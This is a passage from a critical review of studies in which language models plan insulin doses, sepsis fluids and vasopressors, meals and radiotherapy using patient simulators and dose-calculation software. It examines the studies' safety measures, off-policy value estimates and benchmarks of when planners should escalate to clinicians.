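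Li and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to planning. Over seven simulated days, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.1 when it started each day without notes on the patient, 74.4 when it kept notes, and 78.7 when it also reviewed each day and wrote a plan for later control. The experiment covered only six patient set-ups, with one run each, but no run had enough low glucose to reduce the low-glucose score. A simulator check would fit well after the evening review, when there is plenty of time to test the next day's plan.

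Two of their case studies show where such a check would not be enough on its own. In one, a nine-year-old virtual girl misses breakfast after her bolus and then exercises, while her sensor reads far too high. Claude Opus 5.5 requested a fingerstick test, which gave 50 mg/dL when the sensor had shown about 94, and it responded with 12 g of fast-acting carbohydrate. Over the three days, her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.5% of the time, compared with 11% with OpenAPS. A simulation based on the sensor reading would have started 44 mg/dL too high and could have made more insulin look safe for a child whose glucose was already dangerously low. The loop would be safer if it required a fingerstick test before simulating whenever the readings look doubtful.

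In the other case, an adolescent girl has an infusion site that keeps leaking. Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the infusion set after almost 13 hours, which raised insulin delivery from 15% to 100%. When the leak came back on the second and third days, the model attributed its effects to unreported food or a change in insulin needs, and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 boluses in three days. Her glucose was between 72 and 144 mg/dL only 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS.

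A simulator that modeled the infusion site as working would have predicted a steep fall in glucose after so many boluses, and would probably have rejected most of them. That would have limited the insulin but not revealed the leak. The software could detect the leak by comparing each prediction with the readings that follow. If glucose repeatedly fails to fall after a correction, the loop should stop approving insulin and prompt the user to check the infusion site and test for ketones.

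## Experiments with patient models learned from records

The experiments on virtual patients used equations for glucose and insulin. In intensive care, researchers instead use patient models learned from records, which show only what happened under the treatments clinicians chose. Those choices depended on the patient's condition. For example, the sickest patients receive the largest doses of drugs that raise blood pressure, and many of them die. A model fitted to their records can predict deaths accurately and still be wrong about how the same patient would have done on a smaller dose, and planning treatment requires that second prediction.

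### SepsisAgent and its patient model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Clinicians raise it by giving fluid through a vein and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs or harm the kidneys, so a treatment that helps for a few hours can leave the patient worse off days later.

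*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SepsisAgent, a language-model planner for treating sepsis. The researchers took 20,092 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital, and used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. A third of the patients died within 90 days. The data run from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps. At each step, 42 variables describe the patient, and the planner picks one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible combinations.

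The patient model is a small recurrent neural network. It takes the stay so far and a candidate treatment, then predicts each changing variable four hours later as a mean and a spread. A second part estimates the risk of death within 90 days from 48 hours of data. When one patient who died is compared with one who survived, it gives the higher risk to the patient who died in about 80% of cases. The average error for the four-hour predictions is 0.316, apparently in standardised units. This error is hard to judge without comparing it to that of the simplest forecast, which is that nothing changes in four hours. Both figures measure accuracy under the treatments that patients actually received, not under the alternatives a planner might propose.

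In SepsisAgent, the language model proposes up to three treatments, and the patient model predicts the result of each. The language model then either refines its proposals in another round or commits to a treatment for the next four hours. It interprets the predictions itself, and there is no acceptance rule that would let an outside program reject a bad choice.

In the longest example in Wu and colleagues' paper, a 76-year-old man arrives with adequate blood pressure and slightly raised lactate, which may mean his tissues are short of oxygen. The agent simulates giving him three different amounts of fluid, all without a vasopressor.

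| | On arrival | Low fluid | Medium fluid | Very high fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 69.8 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Urine over four hours (mL) | 600 | 56 | 1,719 | 679 |
| Platelets (thousand per µL) | 151 | 59 | 220 | 181 |

It chose the very high fluid dose, citing better lactate and blood pressure. But the predicted differences between doses are hard to attribute to fluid. A low dose would not cut the platelet count by more than half in four hours, and urine output jumps up and then down again as the dose rises. Wu and colleagues write that the simulator returns the predicted mean, but one of their equations describes a random draw, which would explain the jumps.

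In either case, the agent receives one number per variable without the spread, although the network calculates it. The agent therefore can't tell whether a lactate of 1.3 instead of 2.3 reflects the treatment or noise, and choosing the best of three noisy predictions favours one whose error makes the treatment look better than it is. After the agent committed to very high fluid, lactate was 1.8 and pressure was 77.1, both less favourable than predicted. These new readings also seem to come from the learned model rather than a real patient, since they include a liver enzyme level of −10.7, which no laboratory could measure.

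### Simulator access without training

Wu and colleagues first gave the simulator to three general language models with no special training. They compared the models' choices on 725 test stays when the models worked alone, with the simulator, and with the simulator plus a short text based on sepsis guidelines. The text includes, for example, a target mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg for patients on vasopressors.

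A decision counts as extreme overdosing if the model gives a high vasopressor dose when blood pressure is above 95 mmHg. It counts as extreme underdosing if the model gives no vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is below 55 mmHg.

| | Overdosing | Underdosing | Follows guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.19% | 0.35% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 2.18% | 0.66% | 80.6% |
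| with simulator | 2.87% | 0.59% | 84.1% |
| with simulator and guidelines | 1.60% | 0.58% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 2.58% | 1.19% | 96.4% |
| with simulator | 2.60% | 1.90% | 93.6% |
| with simulator and guidelines | 1.16% | 0.78% | 95.2% |
| o3 alone | 1.57% | 0.72% | 90.6% |
| with simulator | 1.72% | 0.64% | 92.1% |
| with simulator and guidelines | 0.24% | 0.09% | 96.9% |

With the simulator alone, all three models overdosed more often. The 725 stays contain roughly 8,400 decisions, so the increase is about 13 decisions for o3, about two for Gemini-3-Flash and close to 60 for GPT-4.1-mini. The increases for o3 and Gemini-3-Flash could be chance, but the one for GPT-4.1-mini probably isn't. Gemini-3-Flash also underdosed noticeably more often. Access to the simulator doesn't seem to have made general models safer, and it sometimes seems to have made them less safe.

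Adding the guideline text had a much larger effect, cutting o3's overdosing from 1.72% to 0.24%. But the experiment didn't test the guideline text without the simulator. A few sentences about blood pressure targets might alone have produced the whole improvement, and if so, the simulator would have added only cost (about $0.31 per stay for Gemini-3-Flash).

### Estimating a policy's value from past records

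Safety rules of this kind catch extreme doses but don't show whether more patients would survive. Wu and colleagues couldn't test that on patients, so they used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how well a treatment policy would have worked. A policy is any rule for choosing treatments, including the pattern of treatments a language model chooses.

The simplest of their three estimates is weighted importance sampling. It gives more weight to stays in which clinicians happened to do what the new policy would have done:

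weight of a stay = product over its decisions of (policy's probability of the recorded action / clinicians' probability of that action)

estimated value = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

In training, the score is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not, with small adjustments along the way. The evaluation appears to use the same scale.

A stay's weight is the product of the ratios at each decision, and a stay has about 12 decisions. If the policy is twice as likely as clinicians to choose the recorded action at every step, the weight is 2¹², or 4,096, compared with 1/4,096 if it is half as likely. A few stays can therefore determine the result. Suppose three stays have weights of 8, 1 and 1, and only the first patient survived. With survival scored as 15 and death as −15, the estimate is (8 × 15 − 15 − 15)/10, or 9. If the first patient had also died, it would be −15.

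The problem is worse for a policy that always gives the same answer. If it agrees with clinicians on 60% of decisions, independently each time, it matches all 12 decisions in a 12-step stay 0.2% of the time, so only one or two of the 725 stays would count. Language models can spread their choices over several actions, which helps, but Wu and colleagues don't explain how they turned the models' answers into probabilities.

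The second estimate, weighted per-decision importance sampling, weights the reward at each step separately, using only the decisions up to that step. The third, doubly robust estimation, starts from another model's prediction of how well the policy would do and uses the weighted records to correct it. With enough data, this estimate is accurate if either the prediction or the weights are right. But when a policy chooses treatments that clinicians rarely gave, few records can correct the prediction, so the estimate is mostly extrapolation.

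All three estimates assume that the recorded variables include everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcome. If a doctor held back fluid because a patient's lungs sounded wet, and nobody recorded the lung sounds, the weights for that patient are wrong.

| | Doubly robust | Weighted importance sampling | Per-decision version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 |
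| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 8.17 | 9.09 | 13.98 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 11.33 |
| o3 with simulator and guidelines | 9.46 | 10.27 | 22.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

Access to the simulator halved the value of Gemini-3-Flash's policy by one estimate, but the value rose by another, so it is unclear from these estimates whether access helped.

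Converting the scores into death rates helps check whether they are believable. If 67% of patients survive, the average score is 15 × 0.67 − 15 × 0.33, or about 5, which matches the clinicians' first two figures. On the same scale, SepsisAgent's doubly robust score of 10.01 means that about 17% of patients would die instead of 33%. Halving deaths would be an extraordinary result for a change in fluids and vasopressors alone. The estimates also imply that Qwen3-4B, the small language model that Wu and colleagues later trained to become SepsisAgent, would lower mortality to 24% before any training, although it breaks the guidelines in 22% of its decisions. More likely, the estimates are too high for policies that depart from what clinicians did.

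The per-decision figures are also inflated. Clinicians score 10.82, twice the average that their patients' outcomes imply, and SepsisAgent's 23.40 is well above the 15 points given for survival. The formula averages each step's rewards over only the stays still in progress, which inflates the total when stays have different lengths. For example, if two patients survive, one after one step and the other after two, the first step averages 15 and 0 to give 7.5. The second step has only one patient and gives 15. The total is 22.5, although neither patient scored more than 15. The printed doubly robust formula also seems to count early weights more than once, though this may be a notation error.

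### Training a planner to use the simulator

Wu and colleagues concluded from the first test that a planner has to learn how to use a simulator. They trained Qwen3-4B in three stages:

1. **Predicting and recommending.** The model learned from about 100,000 examples to predict death in hospital, to predict whether the patient would need a vasopressor within 24 hours, and to recommend a treatment. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in the examples after seeing what the doctor had done.
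2. **Imitating the loop.** It then learned from about 1,000 worked examples of proposing, simulating and refining. GPT-4.1 wrote these too, and each had to end with the doctor's actual choice.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** Finally, it treated simulated patients over whole stays and learned from the resulting rewards, using about 3,000 trajectories.

In the second stage, GPT-4.1 had to justify the doctor's choice whatever the simulator predicted, so the model may have learned to explain predictions away instead of using them as evidence.

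In the third stage, the reward combined survival with changes in lactate and in the SOFA score, which grades organ failure from 0 to 24, and subtracted 10 points for breaking the guidelines. In the part of the reward given at each step, lactate counted for far more than organ failure. A drop of 1 mmol/L in lactate earned about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point drop in the SOFA score. This may help explain why the agent in the example preferred the treatment with the lowest predicted lactate.

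Guideline adherence rose from 78% to 88% after the first stage and 97% after the second, and reinforcement learning added only one more percentage point. The value estimated by weighted importance sampling fell slightly over the first two stages, from 7.34 to 6.81, then rose to 11.14 after the third. The safety gains therefore came mostly from imitation, and the evidence that reinforcement learning improves outcomes depends on these doubtful value estimates.

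The finished SepsisAgent overdosed in 0.14% of decisions and underdosed in 0.08%, the lowest rates of any system tested and slightly below the clinicians' own. It takes about six seconds per decision, which is fast enough for decisions made every four hours. But its lead over o3 with the simulator and the guidelines is small. It overdosed in about eight fewer decisions out of 8,400, and Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They show more convincingly that a model with 4 billion parameters can match a much larger general model on these measures.

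When Wu and colleagues repeated the training with a more accurate patient model, a transformer network, two of the three value estimates rose and the third fell. They also ran SepsisAgent on 2,862 stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier database, where it scored highest on two of the three estimates. They describe these stays as out of distribution, but both databases come from the same hospital and cover overlapping years, so this is a weak test of how the system would do at other hospitals.

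### What the safety measures leave out

Two doctors and two people with master's degrees in medicine, all from emergency medicine, checked apparent failures in a sample of 241 stays. They confirmed overdosing in 7.1% of stays with o3 and the simulator, 7.8% with Gemini-3-Flash and 10.3% with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.8% (two stays) with SepsisAgent. Wu and colleagues describe the typical failure as greedy, because the language model chooses doses for the predicted rise in blood pressure over the next four hours without accounting for the harm that continued high doses can do.

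That explanation is plausible, but the analysis has no figures for the same models without the simulator, so it can't show that the simulator caused the greed. The comparison with SepsisAgent may also be uneven, because SepsisAgent has the guidelines in its prompt and the 7.1% probably describes o3 without them. With the guideline text, o3 overdosed in only about 20 decisions across all 725 stays, and the 7.1% is 17 failed stays in a sample of 241, which would account for nearly all of those decisions.

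A more serious gap is that only vasopressor doses can count as overdoses. No amount of fluid does, even though Wu and colleagues open their paper by warning about giving too much. The guideline text sets a minimum for early fluid but no maximum.

The example of the 76-year-old man shows how much this can miss. At hour 48, his blood pressure is 86.5 mmHg and his lactate is normal, so he has no obvious need for more fluid. His creatinine, which rises when the kidneys are failing, has gone from 1.1 to 1.6 mg/dL, and his urine output has dropped from 600 to 185 mL per four hours. A rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours is enough to diagnose acute kidney injury. The agent writes that there is no evidence of it and continues giving very high doses of fluid, on the grounds that this is "the early phase of sepsis management". The simulated patient then becomes well enough to leave intensive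 care, and none of these decisions would count as unsafe.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned something about patients that it could use to make predictions without the simulator. The chance of correctly ranking a pair of patients by whether they would need a vasopressor within 24 hours rose from 71% in the untrained model to 75% after the second stage and 80% after the third. This is some of the better evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on off-policy evaluation. However, Wu and colleagues didn't test which treatments the agent would choose without the simulator, so how much the simulator helps the trained agent remains unknown.

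### Re-dosing until the alarm stops

DIETS, the insulin system of Zeng and colleagues, comes closer to a simulator check because it has an acceptance rule. Its language model keeps revising the doses until a glucose predictor raises no alarm. The predictor is a learned patient model. One version was fitted to public records from 112 people in Shanghai with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, and another to eight weeks of data from six people in the United States.

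Zeng and colleagues never tested this loop as a whole. They measured how well language models estimate the nutrients in dishes, how closely the proposed doses match recorded ones, and how accurately the predictor forecasts glucose. They ran no experiment on the re-dosing step, and their 2024 paper doesn't report how often the alarm went off, how many rounds the language model needed, or whether its new doses were better than the old ones.

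The average dose error of 0.064 units of insulin per 15-minute slot is less impressive than it looks, because most slots contain no bolus. Someone who takes three boluses of 6 units in a day uses 18 units over 96 slots, so a program that always predicted zero would have an average error of only 0.19 units. Adjusting the final layer to a patient's own data didn't reliably reduce the error. It rose to 0.125 with one day of data, and was 0.060 with three days, 0.071 with six and 0.055 with ten.

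The predictor's accuracy also doesn't show that the loop would work. Zeng and colleagues tested it on the insulin doses people took, but the loop uses it to predict what would happen with different doses. People take large boluses with large meals, and glucose often rises afterwards. If the food records are incomplete, a learned model can associate more insulin with higher glucose. The language model would then add insulin to correct a predicted high, the predictor would forecast an even higher value, and the language model would add still more. A simple test would be to change only the dose and check that predicted glucose falls when the dose rises, but Zeng and colleagues don't report one.

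### Changing the meal instead of the insulin

*From Prediction to Intervention*, from August 2026, compares planning with and without the loop, which DIETS does not do. Its main agent first adjusts the portions of a meal's existing ingredients, keeping total energy within 10% of the original. If that isn't enough, it may swap a few ingredients, such as one staple food for another. It uses the same screening rules and glucose predictor as the baseline agent described earlier. Before trying again, the language model receives its best attempts and recent failures.

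The predictor uses neural networks to forecast glucose and a mechanistic absorption equation to describe how the effect of a meal or drug fades, with rates fitted to each person. Its typical error over two hours was between 10 and 17 mg/dL across four sets of records.

The table gives the predicted area under the glucose rise in the two hours after a meal, where lower is better.

| Records | Original meal | One proposal, no loop | Full loop |
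|---|---|---|---|
| BIG IDEAS (16 people without diabetes or with prediabetes) | 214.8 | 189.8 | 142.7 |
| CGMacros (45 people, 14 with type 2 diabetes) | 225.6 | 196.4 | 158.7 |
| Shanghai, type 1 diabetes (12 people) | 140.4 | 174.4 | 122.0 |
| Shanghai, type 2 diabetes (100 people) | 163.7 | 161.6 | 137.1 |

*From Prediction to Intervention* reports that for people with type 1 diabetes, the predicted glucose rise from the language model's suggested meals was 24% larger than from the food they had actually eaten when the loop was not used, and 13% smaller when it was. The model's general knowledge of healthy food was evidently a poor guide to these patients' glucose, at least as the predictor estimates it.

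Nobody ate the revised meals, so their effects were only predicted, and the predictor that scored them had also guided the revisions. Banerjee and Gupta's insulin experiments have the same circularity. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different predictor, GluFormer, and found similar reductions, but GluFormer also seems to have guided the revisions that it scored. Revising the meals with one predictor and scoring them with the other would be more informative. The area measure also can't detect a risk for people on insulin, who may end up with too much of it if they have already taken a bolus for the original meal and then eat one that raises glucose less. The researchers report time in hypoglycaemia separately, but the agent doesn't optimise for it.

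### Filtering actions on unfamiliar patients

A learned patient model is most useful if it still works for patients who differ from those in its training data. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using reinforcement-learning controllers instead of a language model. The filter they added doesn't depend on where a proposal comes from, so the result is also relevant to language-model planners.

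Kwon and colleagues built a simulator from the UVA/Padova equations and extended it to type 2 diabetes. They trained each of eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which maximise a reward while keeping a measure of risk under a limit, to recommend boluses and meals for a single virtual patient. They then tested every controller on nine other patients from the same age group, for seven days instead of one. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for every algorithm except PCPO, which had performed badly from the start.

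The filter, called a predictive shield, combines each of the controller's highest-rated boluses with every possible meal size. A learned model predicts glucose for up to two hours after each combination, and the shield penalises any combination predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL or too high. The model adapts to each patient without retraining by finding the mixture of typical glucose responses that best fits the patient's recent data.

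The table shows time in range before filtering and the change, in percentage points, when the shield was on.

| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
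| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Filtering helped on new patients by an average of 5.6 points over the three groups, which recovers a little under two-thirds of the average loss. The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract come only from type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points, but the average of all eight results is 4.5. Their figure appears to leave out CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that got slightly worse. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the shield raised time in range for three algorithms but also made glucose swing more widely.

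A rule-based shield with fixed thresholds often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then responded with food, which pushed glucose too high again. But with the worst controllers, the fixed rules could do better than the predictive shield. The predictive shield mostly chooses among the controller's own suggestions, so it can do little when all of them are bad, and a simulator check on a language model's plans has the same limit.

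Kwon and colleagues also prove a safety bound. Suppose the probability that the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at any point in the forecast is at most 5%. Then an action that never takes predicted glucose below 80 mg/dL keeps real glucose above 70 with a probability of at least 95%. The shield used in the experiments is less strict than the theorem requires. It makes risky actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. It also stops making predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it recommend rescue food repeatedly. The simulator blocks boluses when glucose is below 70, but neither check applies between 70 and 80, so a bolus can go through.

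The controllers had never treated the new patients, but the predictor may have learned from their data. Kwon and colleagues trained it on 15 days of simulated glucose for each age group and tested it on five more days, and they don't report holding out any patients. The predictor's average error was 2.8 mg/dL over two hours, compared with 16 to 20 for Zeng and colleagues' predictor on real records. Simulated days are also more orderly than real ones. The controller knows the time and size of the next scheduled meal, and the virtual patient follows its advice, apart from small random errors in the amounts.

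The new patients differ in insulin sensitivity, absorption and other parameters, but all follow the same equations. Kwon and colleagues write that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the shield's forecasts. Their experiment supports using the shield for patients whose bodies work the same way at different rates, if the predictor can infer those rates from recent data.

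## Tests in radiotherapy planning software

Radiotherapy planning avoids much of this uncertainty about untried treatments, because software can calculate quite accurately how much radiation a set of beams will deposit in each part of the body. Hospitals already plan treatments by setting goals, checking the calculated dose and adjusting the goals. Researchers can therefore have a language model adjust the goals without building a new simulator.

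### How the planning loop works

Planning software divides each beam into many small beamlets. If x is the list of their intensities, the dose in every voxel (a small block of tissue) is

d = Ax

where A gives the dose that each beamlet adds to each voxel per unit of intensity. An optimiser looks for the intensities with the lowest total penalty. Each goal, such as a minimum dose to the tumour or a maximum dose to the spinal cord, adds a penalty when the dose misses it, multiplied by a weight. Tumours often touch or overlap healthy organs, so the goals compete, and the weights determine which of them gives way. Normally a specialist called a dosimetrist sets the goals and weights, runs the optimiser, looks at the dose and tries again. In the studies below, a language model does this job and leaves the beam intensities to the optimiser.

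Planners summarise the dose to a structure, in gray (Gy), with dose-volume measures. D99 is the dose that at least 99% of the structure's volume receives, and D0.1cc is the dose that its hottest 0.1 cm³ receives. V12Gy is the volume that receives at least 12 Gy.

The software predicts radiation dose but not the body's response. It can show that a salivary gland will receive 25 Gy, but not whether the patient will end up with a dry mouth. It accounts for biology only through dose limits, which clinicians set from experience. Staff review and approve the finished plan before treatment starts, which leaves time to revise it, whereas an insulin user may act on a plan alone and within minutes.

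Repeated attempts are also less risky here than with a glucose simulator, because dose calculations have much less error, so a bad plan is less likely to pass by exploiting one. Extra attempts mostly just take more time. The remaining risk is that the patient lies slightly differently on the day or loses weight during treatment. This matters particularly for protons, which stop at a depth that depends on the tissue in their path. In *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026), one program makes a first plan automatically and a language model refines it according to the physician's instructions. The system doesn't yet include robust optimisation, which tests a plan against such shifts. The paper calls this critical for proton plans.

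### From GPT-RadPlan to clinical software

*Automated radiotherapy treatment planning guided by GPT-4Vision* (Liu, Pastor-Serrano and colleagues, 2024) introduced GPT-RadPlan, an early system of this kind. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received three approved plans as examples. It then examined dose images and tables for each new patient, wrote a critique and chose new weights. The test covered 17 prostate and 13 head-and-neck cancers. GPT-RadPlan took about two to three hours per plan. It needed three to six rounds, compared with seven to ten for a scripted planner and more than 50 for a numerical search.

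On average, GPT-RadPlan's plans gave healthy organs about 5 Gy less than the clinical plans did. However, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-RadPlan in matRad, an open-source research program, while the dosimetrists made the clinical plans in Eclipse, a commercial one. Some of the difference may come from the software and not the language model. GPT-RadPlan's head-and-neck plans also had a less even dose in the main target than the clinical plans, and they couldn't meet every clinical requirement at once, which Liu and colleagues say is common in practice.

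In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1 to Eclipse itself, which removed the difference in software. "Zero-shot" means that the model saw no earlier plans. On 20 head-and-neck cases, its plans were about as good as the approved clinical ones. The median dose to the pharynx averaged 39.9 Gy, compared with 47.5 Gy in the clinical plans, while the maximum dose to the brainstem was slightly higher, at 24.6 Gy compared with 22.1 Gy. In the paper's detailed example, planning took a few rounds and under five minutes.

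The result depended on telling the model how the optimiser behaves. Eclipse penalises the square of the excess dose, so the pressure to reduce an organ's dose weakens as the dose approaches the goal. A dosimetrist who wants the larynx at 30 Gy therefore has to enter a lower number. GPT-4.1 did much worse without such hints. The median larynx dose averaged 36.2 Gy instead of 29.4 Gy, and the maximum dose to the spinal cord plus a 5 mm margin averaged 48.9 Gy instead of 44.5 Gy.

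*An Iterative LLM Framework for SIBT Utilizing RAG-Based Adaptive Weight Optimization* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to brachytherapy, in which doctors implant radioactive seeds in the tumour through needles. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, running on the researchers' own computer, adjusted three to six weights using passages retrieved from textbooks and guidelines. The researchers compared the resulting plans for 23 patients with the clinical plans and with fixed-weight plans.

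The language model took 5.3 rounds and 3.7 minutes on average. Its plans covered the tumour about as well as the clinical ones and used nine needles on average instead of ten. Fixed weights overdosed more of the target, giving at least twice the prescribed dose to 63% of it, compared with 52% with the language model. The hottest 1% of the healthy organs received 98.5 Gy in the language model's plans and 129.9 Gy in the clinical plans, but only eight of the 23 patients had any organs outlined for measurement.

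In GPT-RadPlan, the language model also judges whether its own plan is good enough. It is safer to have ordinary code compare the dose with the limits, since this takes only arithmetic. Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, describe a plan-evaluation system in which software checks the limits and scores the plan, and the language model only writes up the results. In end-to-end tests, the model's summaries always agreed with the software's calculations.

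### Requests with a known correct decision

All three planning studies judged the language model by the dose in its finished plans. That leaves out the decisions it makes while planning, especially when the request is faulty. If a plan misses a goal, its dose doesn't show whether the goal was impossible or the planning was poor.

Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, built a benchmark in which the correct decision is known in advance. It uses head-and-neck cases from OpenKBP-Opt, a public dataset that includes the matrix A for each patient, so anyone can recalculate the dose of a submitted plan. The planner can submit a plan or escalate the case, meaning that it stops and asks for review. It has 15 actions and three runs of the optimiser. For the 30 test patients, Nusrat and Thind created up to six tasks each:

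- **Routine planning**, with the standard goals.
- **A conflicting note**, in which a physician's comment contradicts a formal goal. The formal goal takes precedence, but the planner should point out the conflict.
- **A missing structure**, in which a goal names the left optic nerve and the case has no outline of it.
- **A coverage contradiction**, in which 99% of the tumour target must receive at least 78 or 78.5 Gy while no part of the body may exceed 77 Gy.
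- **An overlap contradiction**, in which the target and the jawbone share tissue that would need a high dose for one goal and a low dose for the other.
- **A feasible control**, with a strict spinal cord limit that a stored plan has met along with every other hard goal.

The overlap task is the hardest to recognise because neither goal looks wrong by itself. In one patient, the target and the jawbone share 631 voxels. The target needs at least 53.2 Gy and the jawbone may receive at most 47.7 Gy, but both goals allow exceptions: up to 286 target voxels may fall short, and up to 3 jawbone voxels may go over. Every shared voxel breaks one goal or the other. The exceptions cover only 289 of them, so no plan can meet both goals. In general, the request is impossible if

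O > m + n

where O is the number of shared voxels and m and n are the two allowances. The proof doesn't depend on how good the optimiser is.

Nusrat and Thind compared four systems. The first is a scripted controller, which sets the goals, raises the priority of any that fail and submits a plan. The second runs arithmetic checks for missing structures and for the two contradictions before it starts the controller. In the third, a language model reviews the request once, then escalates it or passes it to the controller. The fourth is the full agent, in which a language model performs every planning step. They ran the last two with GPT-5.6 Terra, a large commercial model, and with Ministral 3 8B, a small open model on a desktop computer.

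The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in the correct decision. The overall score averages the tasks within each patient.

| System | Missing structure | Coverage contradiction | Overlap contradiction | Feasible control | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Arithmetic checks + controller | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 99.2 |
| One review + controller, Terra | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 95.4 |
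| Full agent, Terra | 100 | 96.6 | 25 | 100 | 92.1 |
| One review + controller, Ministral | 60.0 | 22.4 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 31.7 |
| Full agent, Ministral | 63.3 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 43.5 |

The overall scores overstate performance. The controller scores 60% without recognising any contradictions, and the overlap task makes up only 9% of the total because only ten patients have one. With Terra, both designs caught nearly every problem visible in the request's wording but missed half or more of the overlap contradictions, even though the case summary contained the numbers they needed. The arithmetic checks used the same summary and missed only one overlap contradiction, in which the shared voxels exceeded the allowances by two.

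That 99.2% isn't a fair target for a general planner, since Nusrat and Thind wrote the checks for these particular contradictions, and the checks would not catch a different conflict. But the conflicts they do cover are easy to state in code, and there is little reason to have a language model do that arithmetic.

Ministral's single review scored 30% on the overlap tasks, but its explanations for escalating them never mentioned the jawbone. If an escalation counts only when the reason is right, the score falls to 5%. The review also broke the required reply format in 113 of 188 attempts.

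Terra was also inconsistent. Nusrat and Thind ran each task twice, and the single review reached the same decision both times on only six of the ten overlap tasks. The full agent never escalated the same overlap task twice. This suggests a simple improvement, which is to run each task twice and escalate if either run does. In the published results, that rule would have caught seven of the ten overlap contradictions with the single review and five with the full agent. It would have raised no false alarms on the feasible controls, since Terra escalated none of them.

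The language model was most useful in the cases with conflicting notes. Neither scripted system reads the notes, so neither reported a conflict. The single review flagged the note or escalated in all 60 attempts. The full agent flagged it in 59, and the connection failed in the other. The single review escalated about half of these cases, although the instructions already said that the formal goal takes precedence. Flagging and escalating both earned credit, but in a busy clinic the escalations would give staff work that the planner could have done.

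### Impossible goals and poor plans

With Terra, all four systems submitted a plan for every feasible control, which counts as the correct decision, but 24% of those plans missed a hard goal. Usually the tumour received too little radiation or the body's maximum dose was too high. When Nusrat and Thind gave the controller's optimiser ten times as many steps, the same six patients' plans failed on the same goals, so the controller was giving the optimiser the wrong instructions.

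The stored plans came from a simple recipe with the original search budget. It gave the hard goals a priority of 1,000 and everything else a priority of 1, then tightened the spinal cord goal between runs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Nusrat and Thind set the limits from what the recipe had achieved and left out patients for whom it failed. Even so, a planner that can't meet a goal could try the recipe before reporting failure.

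When a plan misses some goals, the person who receives it may not be able to tell whether the plan is poor or the request was impossible. The full agent with Terra submitted plans for impossible requests in 15 of the 20 overlap attempts, each with a list of unmet goals but no statement that the request was impossible. It also submitted plans with such a list for 12 feasible controls, where another plan had met the missed goals. A physicist would need to drop a goal in the first group and look for a better plan in the second, but the lists don't show which group a plan belongs to.

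The instructions partly explain this. They told the language model to escalate a request as infeasible only after showing that hard goals were incompatible, and otherwise to submit a plan and report what it had missed. A planner that can't show incompatibility will therefore submit a plan. Two kinds of escalation would help, one for goals the planner has proved contradictory and one for three failed attempts with no known reason.

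### When to stop and ask a person

Nusrat and Thind also examined the records of SAGE, their group's planning agent for radiosurgery, which delivers a high dose to a small brain target. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (2025), SAGE stops when a plan meets every clinical goal, and a reviewer accepts the plan or sends it back for refinement. This stopping rule does not cover cases where the goals are never met.

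SAGE met all five goals in 35 of 39 runs. The other four runs, two for each of two patients, used all ten attempts, and one goal failed on every attempt. In one patient's first run, the volume of normal brain receiving at least 12 Gy stayed between 11.6 and 12.3 cm³, above the limit of 10 cm³. The language model named the failing goals correctly in all 88 of its replies across the 39 runs. It kept trying because its instructions gave it no way to stop or ask for review.

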